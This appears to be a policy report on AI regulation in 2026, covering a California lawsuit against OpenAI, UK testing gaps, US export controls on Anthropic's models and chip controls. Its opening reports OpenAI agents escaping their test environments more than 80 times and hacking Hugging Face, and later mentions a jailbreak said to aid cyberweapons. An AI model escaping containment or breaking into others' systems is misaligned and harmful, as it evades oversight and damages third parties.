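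Bonta wants an injunction, an order to remove the alleged nuisance, and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation against each of two defendants. He alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The injunction matters much more, because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. But Bonta filed the case four months after the hack, and nobody knows whether a judge will accept that a software test can be a public nuisance. The complaint describes another escape on 20 September, when OpenAI's systems detected an agent outside its test environment within minutes but the training run continued for two more hours.

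By the end of November, at least 16 states and the European Commission had demanded answers from OpenAI about largely the same events. None of them had inspected the test environment before the hack, and probably none could have insisted on it. Their inquiries overlapped only afterward, when the lack of earlier oversight had already allowed the damage.

### A test that Britain could not insist on

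Britain's AI Security Institute can test a frontier model before release only if the developer provides it. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly.

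The institute had good reason to want this model. In April it had tested an earlier version, Mythos Preview, on a simulated 32-step attack against a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts. The newer model also had relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

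People disagree about how much to infer from one refusal. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". The government pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. Anthropic may submit its next model, which would make Mythos 5.1 an exception. Even then, the institute would be relying on the company's goodwill, and it had no legal remedy when Anthropic refused to submit Mythos 5.1.

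A statutory duty might not have secured access to the model either, because Anthropic could have kept it out of Britain. The Business Secretary objects to compulsory testing for this reason. The EU's difficulty in getting access is only weak evidence against legal powers. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and still had no access to version 5.1. But the AI Act gives the power to evaluate models to the AI Office, not ENISA.

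### A "patchy and confused" framework

Two weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on AI, calling the existing legal framework "patchy and confused". The committee's main complaint was that British law applies to AI mostly at the point of use, so responsibility falls on the organisations that use a system rather than those that designed it. Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

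Suppose the general-purpose model behind the imaginary bank's lending system is biased against women. The Equality Act applies to the bank, because it serves the public, but may not apply to the developer, which sells the model only to other businesses. The Human Rights Act applies to public authorities, so it covers neither company. Strict liability for defective products covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, so it does not cover lending software. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, which summarises the report's findings on these statutes, adds that developers may use contracts to exclude liability for harm. The bank could then have to compensate applicants for a fault it did not create and cannot easily repair.

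People who suffer harm may find the system just as confusing. Stephenson told the committee about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. He had a right not to suffer discrimination, but no obvious way to enforce it except an expensive court case, which he could afford only because the EHRC supported him.

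The ICO, however, told the committee that the challenges AI poses to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. In May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had concluded that the sectoral approach was right, according to the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The ICO's point is persuasive for its own field, where its remit already extends from training to finished apps. But it does not help the driver, who already had a right but found it costly to use, or anyone harmed by a developer the Equality Act does not cover.

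The Joint Committee asked for an AI bill and a single oversight body. The government's 14 November deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### How the United States built up regulatory debt

American law has similar gaps, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, offer a historical explanation. They argue that governments accumulate "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology. The term adapts "technical debt," which the programmer Ward Cunningham used in 1992 to describe hastily written code that works at first but makes later features harder to add.

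Their main example is privacy. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US health department proposed a code for computerised records. It would have banned secret databases, let people see and correct their own records, and limited the use of data to the purpose it was collected for. Congress enacted the principles in the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies. It then dealt with other problems one at a time. A 1978 law limited federal agencies' access to bank records but not what the banks did with them. A 1988 law protected video rental histories, after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's. When companies began collecting data over the internet in the 1990s, no general privacy law applied to them, and the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on its broad authority over unfair and deceptive practices.

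AI developers train their models on data from the web and distribute them through search engines, browsers and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart think a law covering a few frontier companies may be necessary but would not fix the older problems with this data and these distribution channels. They want Congress to rebuild the whole regulatory structure around a new expert agency.

The history explains well why American powers are so uneven, but it is less clear that one comprehensive law would have prevented the gaps. The EU has both a general data protection law and an AI Act, yet officials and lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and a broad statute can become outdated too. The analogy with software is also limited, because programmers can stop adding features while they rewrite old code, but Congress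 cannot stop companies from releasing new models while it debates.

### Why some overlap is useful

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication makes public administration more reliable, much as a second braking system makes a car safer. If two regulators each miss one dangerous product in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred will get past both. Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates, is also harder with several regulators than with one.

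In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi accept that divided authority has costs but doubt that merging agencies is usually the answer. A merger is politically difficult, may waste specialist knowledge, and often just moves the boundary between agencies. They recommend coordination through consultation, formal agreements and joint rules. In 2010, for example, two American agencies with overlapping powers over cars, one regulating greenhouse gas emissions and the other fuel economy, issued their standards together so that carmakers could design a single fleet to meet both.

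The Hugging Face case offers some support for redundancy. California's incident-reporting law did not cover the hack, but the attorney general could still sue under other laws. His complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it disclosed to investigators. If that is true, a second authority uncovered information that the reporting law had not produced.

The benefit of having several authorities check the same thing depends on their mistakes being independent. Authorities that all rely on a developer's account of its own tests will tend to miss the same problems. Duplication also helps only if at least one authority has the necessary power.

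### Testing the reply on Britain's regulators

Britain has tried to coordinate its regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and Ofcom set it up in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum is voluntary and has no regulatory powers of its own.

The forum has been most useful for overlaps. In 2024 it began piloting an advice service that let a firm with a new digital product put a question to several regulators and get one informal answer. The bank, which answers to both the Financial Conduct Authority and the ICO, could have asked there about its lending system. The forum can also help prevent conflicts. Breeze named age checks as the main point where his rules meet the ICO's, because online services must check users' ages without collecting more personal data than necessary. The two regulators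 have published joint statements on how services can comply with both sets of duties.

The forum works as long as the regulators agree. If Ofcom and the ICO could not agree on age checks, it could not overrule either. A House of Lords committee that examined the forum soon after its creation called it "a small step" and worried that it lacked robust ways to resolve conflicts between regulators as its work grew, according to IET's *peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*.

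The forum's membership is also narrow. The EHRC is not a member, although it worked with the forum on one project about fairness in AI. The medicines regulator, which would deal with the triage tool, is not a member either. Breeze said regulators would have to work out whether a particular product was a companion chatbot or a therapy chatbot. The medicines regulator would need to take part in that decision, because a therapy chatbot might be a medical device.

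Even a forum of every regulator could not close the gaps. Ofcom could tell the others about a chatbot outside its remit, but they could not give Ofcom the power to regulate it. They also could not have made Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1.

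## What can existing agencies do to AI developers with powers written for other purposes?

When no regulator has a power written for AI, officials can look for one written for another purpose. US law contains many such incidental powers, because Congress has given presidents and agencies broad authority over trade, defence supplies and national emergencies. In 2026 the federal government used several of them on frontier developers. In June, for example, the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models, whereas Britain's institute could not make the company hand over a model in September.

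The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo, lists eleven powers or groups of powers. It ranks them by how useful they might be for tracking and licensing advanced chips, the training of frontier models and the release of those models. The institute deliberately included some far-fetched powers. It said that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. The table compares the main powers in the top five places.

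| Power | Whom it reaches | What triggers it | What it can compel | Who can review its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Companies in the US | The president considers a step necessary for "national defense", which the act defines broadly | Reports and records; priority for government orders; in theory, a say in who gets chips | Federal courts |
| Export controls | Anyone who sends a controlled item abroad or releases it to a foreign national in the US | Commerce lists the item, or informs a company by letter that it needs a licence | A halt to exports until Commerce grants a licence | Mostly Commerce itself; courts can hear constitutional claims and claims that it clearly exceeded its powers |
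| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with a foreign country or national | The president declares an emergency that arises largely abroad | Bans and conditions on transactions; information about them | Federal courts; Congress can end the emergency |
| Procurement powers | Companies that sell to the federal government, and sometimes their subcontractors | An agency awards a contract or identifies a supply-chain risk | Contract terms; exclusion from federal work | Federal courts |
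| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most companies that deal with the public | The commission suspects an unfair or deceptive practice; an industry study needs no suspicion | Documents and testimony; changes in conduct after a settlement or order | Federal courts, which must also enforce its subpoenas |

### What became of the powers on the list

The Defense Production Act, ranked first, dates from the Korean War. During the Covid pandemic, agencies used it to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used its information-gathering section to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs, security and safety tests. Officials had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of defence industries, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. Critics objected that the act is about production, not restriction.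 The institute found that argument weak but considered an indefinite reporting duty in peacetime historically unusual. No court had settled the question when President Trump revoked the order.

The Defense Production Act is still a threat to developers. In February 2026 the Pentagon warned Anthropic that it might use the act to obtain the company's Claude models on the military's terms. The act could also help developers, because one section lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The president could use that section to grant the antitrust waiver that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for in September.

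Export controls came second. The government has mainly used them in AI to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but the regulations also cover software and technical information. In 2024 the institute considered whether Commerce could forbid a developer to release a model that the department judged too dangerous, and almost exactly that question arose two years later. The institute expected the First Amendment's protection of speech to be the main legal obstacle.

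The third power is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual basis for American sanctions. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the act that would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who might be training a powerful model for cyberattacks. Biden's order also called for that rule. The act has played little part in the disputes of 2026. It exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that term covers a model.

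Conditions on federal money came fourth. A president can add terms to government contracts if they are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing, and courts apply that test leniently. The institute imagined a clause that would stop contractors from publishing an advanced model until someone had checked that it was safe, though a company could escape it by giving up federal work. In July 2025, as part of a campaign against "woke AI", Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

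The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in fifth place, can act against practices that mislead consumers or cause them substantial harm, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits do not outweigh it. The institute suggested that the FTC could treat careless AI development the way it had treated careless data security. Most of its data-security cases ended in settlements in which companies promised better security and accepted outside audits. In a few, the company had to delete models built from illegally collected data. In 2024, though, the institute saw little sign that the FTC wanted to take on AI safety.

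Most of the other powers on the list are unlikely to be much use for regulating AI developers. Officials can review foreign investment in American AI companies, which might keep a developer from coming under Chinese control but would not make its models any safer. The Atomic Energy Act bans the disclosure of data about nuclear weapons, and an advanced model might be able to infer such data from public sources. Laws against biological and chemical weapons prohibit knowingly helping someone to make them, but a court might not accept that releasing a general-purpose model counts as knowing help. The health department's programme for dangerous pathogens is an even weaker basis for regulation. Antitrust law matters mainly because it discourages developers from agreeing to slow down.

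Copyright law has not halted AI training, though it once looked as if it might. The institute calculated that a developer who had trained on 100,000 pirated books could owe $15 billion. But in June 2025 a federal judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies, which hurt the company but did not stop it from training models.

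### The Pentagon labels a supplier a risk

The first big dispute of 2026 was about procurement. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would not accept any restrictions and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that procurement law provides so that agencies can exclude suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or subvert. The institute had imagined the government using contracts to demand more caution from developers, but in this case the government punished a developer for insisting on limits.

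The Pentagon made two designations of Anthropic under different statutes. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

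The two judgments can coexist because they concern different statutes. But the appeals court's reasoning could also be used against most of Anthropic's competitors, because almost any company that runs a model on its own servers can change how the model behaves.

### A classified test and a voluntary framework

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model was unusually good at hacking. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

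One is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". This is a capability threshold, so the amount of compute that went into a model does not matter. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen.

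The other is a voluntary framework for the developers of those models. A developer still working on a model can ask the government whether it is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. This is meant to let companies that run power grids or banks use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before criminals can use it to attack them.

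The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it, and the order does not cite one. Some doubted that the framework would stay voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a disguised system of compulsory approval, and its author had made the same argument when Trump signed the order.

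### Commerce makes Anthropic withdraw two models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its newest and most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

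The letter relied on a power that Commerce had regularly used on chipmakers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce does not have to consult anyone first, and the requirement takes effect immediately. In August 2022, for example, it sent such a letter to the chip designer Nvidia about sales to China and Russia. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

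The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

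Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. In the demonstration the company saw, the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that no safeguard in the industry can withstand every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases.

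Nobody outside the government can settle this, because it has not released its evaluation. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. That is hard to reconcile with a purely technical explanation. Amazon's report may still have been alarming, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying it.

Commerce lifted the controls in stages, first letting a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks. According to DW, he withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, after the company promised, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.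 National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

### Is a conversation with a model an export?

The legal basis for the letter depended on what counts as exporting an AI model. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a French engineer reads controlled chip designs in California, the designs count as exported to France. The rule applies only if there is a "release" of the technology.

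Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user of Fable 5 receives no such release. The user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover such use.

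Commerce could reply that using a model can reveal how it works through distillation, in which a competitor sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a release, even though people can work backwards from the program to its human-readable code. It is difficult to see why the risk of copying should count for AI models but not for other software.

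Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology as information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building one, those instructions might be an export. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but the letter applied to the models as a whole. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers, which the two sides disputed.

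The weights fit the law best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom may have been the people best able to fix the jailbreak.

The letter had other weaknesses. It cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. According to Harvard Law Review, IEEPA would have been no easier to use, because it exempts informational materials. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, called the government's legal case plausible. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, was more doubtful.

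### OpenAI agrees to limit GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while both Anthropic models were still offline, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. The request came from the offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

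OpenAI agreed and released the model the next day to about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called the limits a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default. It also reported that the flagship version had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but had not built a complete working attack on its own. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

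The White House cited no legal power, and OpenAI was free to refuse, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every frontier developer, which made the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI said it was cooperating because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. Both explanations can be true, since a company that expects trouble if it refuses may well conclude that cooperating is quicker.

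### The FTC investigates

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

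This investigation is closer to the purpose of its underlying law than the export controls were to theirs. If a company tells customers that its models are safe while its own records show otherwise, that may be ordinary deception. Cases are harder when the people affected are not customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and the FTC would have to show that careless testing had harmed consumers or was likely to.

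The FTC's powers are also limited. It generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and a company that ignores a subpoena faces no penalty until a court orders it to comply. The FTC gets most of its influence from settlements, which can bind a company for 20 years. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. By early December the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

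### The case for using what is there

Speed is the main argument for incidental powers. The traffic safety agency took 28 months from opening its Autopilot investigation to secure a recall, whereas Fable 5 was offline within hours of the letter. If a model could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids, a regulator that had to publish a proposal and wait for comments would be far too slow. Congress has also not passed a general law on AI, so for now the government must use its existing powers or do nothing.

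The government can also use its existing institutions without coercion. Since 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued before the June order that developers could give the centre their most capable models a few weeks early, an arrangement that would need no new law. The institute opposed formal approval because a later administration could use it as a political weapon.

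Even critics accept part of this case. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Both want Congress to pass a statute that creates this power and sets a fair procedure for using it, so most of the disagreement is about how officials should use the power and who should check them.

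### Secrecy, reversals and favouritism

The administration finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. A government has good reason to classify the details of a hacking test, but secrecy is hard to defend for the framework's ordinary rules about who must do what and when. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare. It remains unclear which models are covered, who has access to the framework and whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

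Britain has a particular interest in the answer about foreign governments, because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a month after the administration finished the framework. There is no evidence that the framework caused this, but British officials have no public text to check.

Tech Policy Press argues that a classified capability test, like a published compute figure, should only be the start of an assessment. Officials should also consider how a developer will release the model, how many people it will reach and how later training has changed it. Developers also cannot work out in advance whether a model will cross a secret threshold, so they have to ask the government.

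Agencies' use of incidental powers is unpredictable as well as secretive. Commerce imposed its controls on a Friday evening and withdrew them 18 days later, without a ruling that would help the next developer. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that a country able to turn AI off overnight would hurt its own AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. Customers worried about a shutoff can switch to Chinese models, including some they can download and run themselves. If many did, the controls would weaken American influence over how people use AI.

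The most serious worry is that officials will abuse these powers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, deepened the suspicion when he celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party's campaign early access to a new model and denies it to the opposition. No such case is known, but under the present arrangement the public might never learn of one.

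Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials turn to emergency controls and private pressure because the United States has no trusted, standard process for assessing a frontier model and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. A regulator with a proper range of powers might have ordered Anthropic to fix the jailbreak within a week, or to switch off only the hacking features. One later proposal would give much of the work to an industry body.

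### Presidential regulation

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) described this way of governing before the 2026 disputes began. The paper uses the term for a president's use of his own powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly contemplate. Ordinarily Congress gives a power to an agency, which must publish its proposed rules, consider comments and defend the result in court. But Congress has also given many powers directly to the president, especially over emergencies and foreign affairs. The procedural rules for agencies do not apply to him, and judges tend to defer to him more.

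Presidents of both parties have used powers written for other purposes. According to a review in Jotwell, Meyer and Sitaraman's examples include Trump's tariffs, his controls on equipment for the electricity grid, and Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to regulate AI. They attribute the growth of the practice partly to gridlock in Congress and partly to the Supreme Court, which has made ambitious action by agencies harder to defend. They expect more of it, and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary rules.

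The June letter does not fit the definition perfectly, because a department sent it under a statute about exports. But it had most of the features that worry Meyer and Sitaraman. The government sent it without public consultation and justified it by national security, and courts had very little room to intervene. The request to OpenAI is even more extreme, because the White House got what it wanted without formally exercising any power.

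### How far a court would let an agency stretch an old law

Courts have become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old statutes. For forty years they followed *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, even if they would have read it differently. The Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still learn from an agency's expertise, and Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so clearly.

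This makes several ideas in the 2024 memo riskier. If the FTC declared that releasing an untested model was an "unfair" practice, a judge would no longer have to accept that reading merely because it was reasonable. A health department that used its pathogen programme to license AI models would probably lose in court. Relying on the Defense Production Act is safer, because it expressly lets the president collect whatever information he considers necessary to administer it.

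Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to climate rules in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. Requiring a licence for every frontier model would very likely be such a decision. In February 2026 the Court ruled that IEEPA, which allows the president to "regulate" imports, does not allow him to impose tariffs. That ruling would make it harder for a president to base a licensing system for AI on the same statute.

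Export controls are perhaps the tool that fits AI models least well, but they are also among the hardest to challenge in court. *Loper Bright* was based on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets companies challenge most agency decisions, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's main provisions. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but this is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake of law. *Loper Bright* may encourage officials to use tools that are harder to challenge, because it makes ordinary regulation riskier.

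The First Amendment also limits what agencies can do. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because computer code can be speech and the government can rarely ban speech in advance. Model weights may be different, because they make a computer do something and no human can read them as a message. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but still recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system.

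The export regulations largely avoid this problem by exempting software that its developer has published without restrictions. This leaves a considerable gap, because a developer who puts a model's weights online for anyone to download may escape the controls applied to Fable 5. Even if the controls applied, it may be too late to act by then, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

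A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the June letter in court on 23 June, arguing that using a model over the internet is not a release of technology and that the models are informational materials. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide. Anthropic had complied from the start and negotiated. A frontier company that loses money every day its model is offline will usually prefer a quick settlement to a long case, so the government may be able to use a doubtful power repeatedly without a court ruling on it.

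## How can governments regulate AI through chips and data centres?

The Commerce Department had to stretch its export rules to cover people who typed questions to Fable 5. Chips fit those rules much better because they are objects that somebody has to ship. Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating compute on four physical properties: detectability (large clusters are hard to hide), excludability (suppliers can turn a buyer away), quantifiability (officials can count chips) and supply chain concentration (very few companies can make the best ones). Data and algorithms largely lack these properties because they are easy to copy.

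### The four properties against the market of 2026

A frontier training run still needs a building full of chips and as much electricity as a town, so a developer would struggle to hide one. Identifying who is using the building is much harder. As American controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. Trade figures showed the rise in imports but not who was renting the chips, and many of the renters were Chinese companies. Smaller clusters are also easy to overlook. A new American rule on renting chips abroad starts at the equivalent of 758 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw about one megawatt and could fit on one floor of an ordinary data centre.

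Smugglers have tested governments' ability to keep chips from particular buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. But export controls still make chips scarce in China. In October 2026, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly sold for about $2.8 million there and about $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Buyers would not pay more than four times the normal price if they could easily get the chips another way.

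Chinese companies got more computing power by renting than that price suggests, and until recently this was apparently legal. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Chinese companies got 24% of their AI computing power by remotely accessing chips in other countries. Data centres could always have excluded these users, because they can cut off a tenant in seconds, but the law did not clearly require them to.

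Computing hardware is easy to quantify. American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. Officials can add up the TPP of all the chips in a building and base a rule on the total. But TPP measures only capacity, so the total is the same whether the chips are training a language model or recommending products to shoppers.

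Because the supply chain is concentrated, one company can change a whole market quickly. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies that may buy its AI chips by more than half this year and has told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. But the government therefore depends on a company that loses sales when controls tighten. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia led a lobbying effort in 2025, with White House support, that removed a chip bill from the annual defence package.

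The concentration may also not last. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips after the first American controls, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C is becoming good enough for many uses, though slower than Nvidia's best. Controls give Chinese buyers a reason to switch to domestic chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that China was trying to become independent in chips long before the controls, so it is unclear how much of this the controls caused.

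### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues think that governments can use compute for three purposes. The first is visibility, knowing who could build what. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each as fast as those in the opening example (4 × 10^14 operations a second). It would need almost five months to do 10^26 FLOP, so officials who know about the chips also know roughly when to expect a model trained with that much compute.

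Allocation means influencing who gets compute. The United States and Britain have programmes that give academics access to AI chips, because most compute belongs to private companies. Export controls also allocate compute, by directing chips away from particular countries. Enforcement means using compute to make developers obey other rules, for example by cutting off a company that skips a mandatory safety test. The paper's authors disagree about which of these policies are desirable.

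Most American compute policy now in force determines which countries can get chips, mainly to keep the United States ahead of China. It does very little about dangerous models that American companies train domestically. Most proposals that would address such models are further from becoming law.

### Chip export controls: law, with frequent changes

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the limits. A year later the government extended the controls to more chips and to companies headquartered in China that operate elsewhere, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

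President Biden's administration went much further in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer. One exception let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). It would have given the US government a say in where companies could build the largest data centres, including in friendly countries.

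Chip companies and American allies objected. In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it. The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile the administration relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there, which AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) describes as roughly 18 months behind the company's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, then began considering licence applications for chips of that class case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them (BIS, 2026).

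Reuters reports that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences. But if all the chips had been H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, their combined capacity would have been more than a thousand times the threshold for the new rule on renting.

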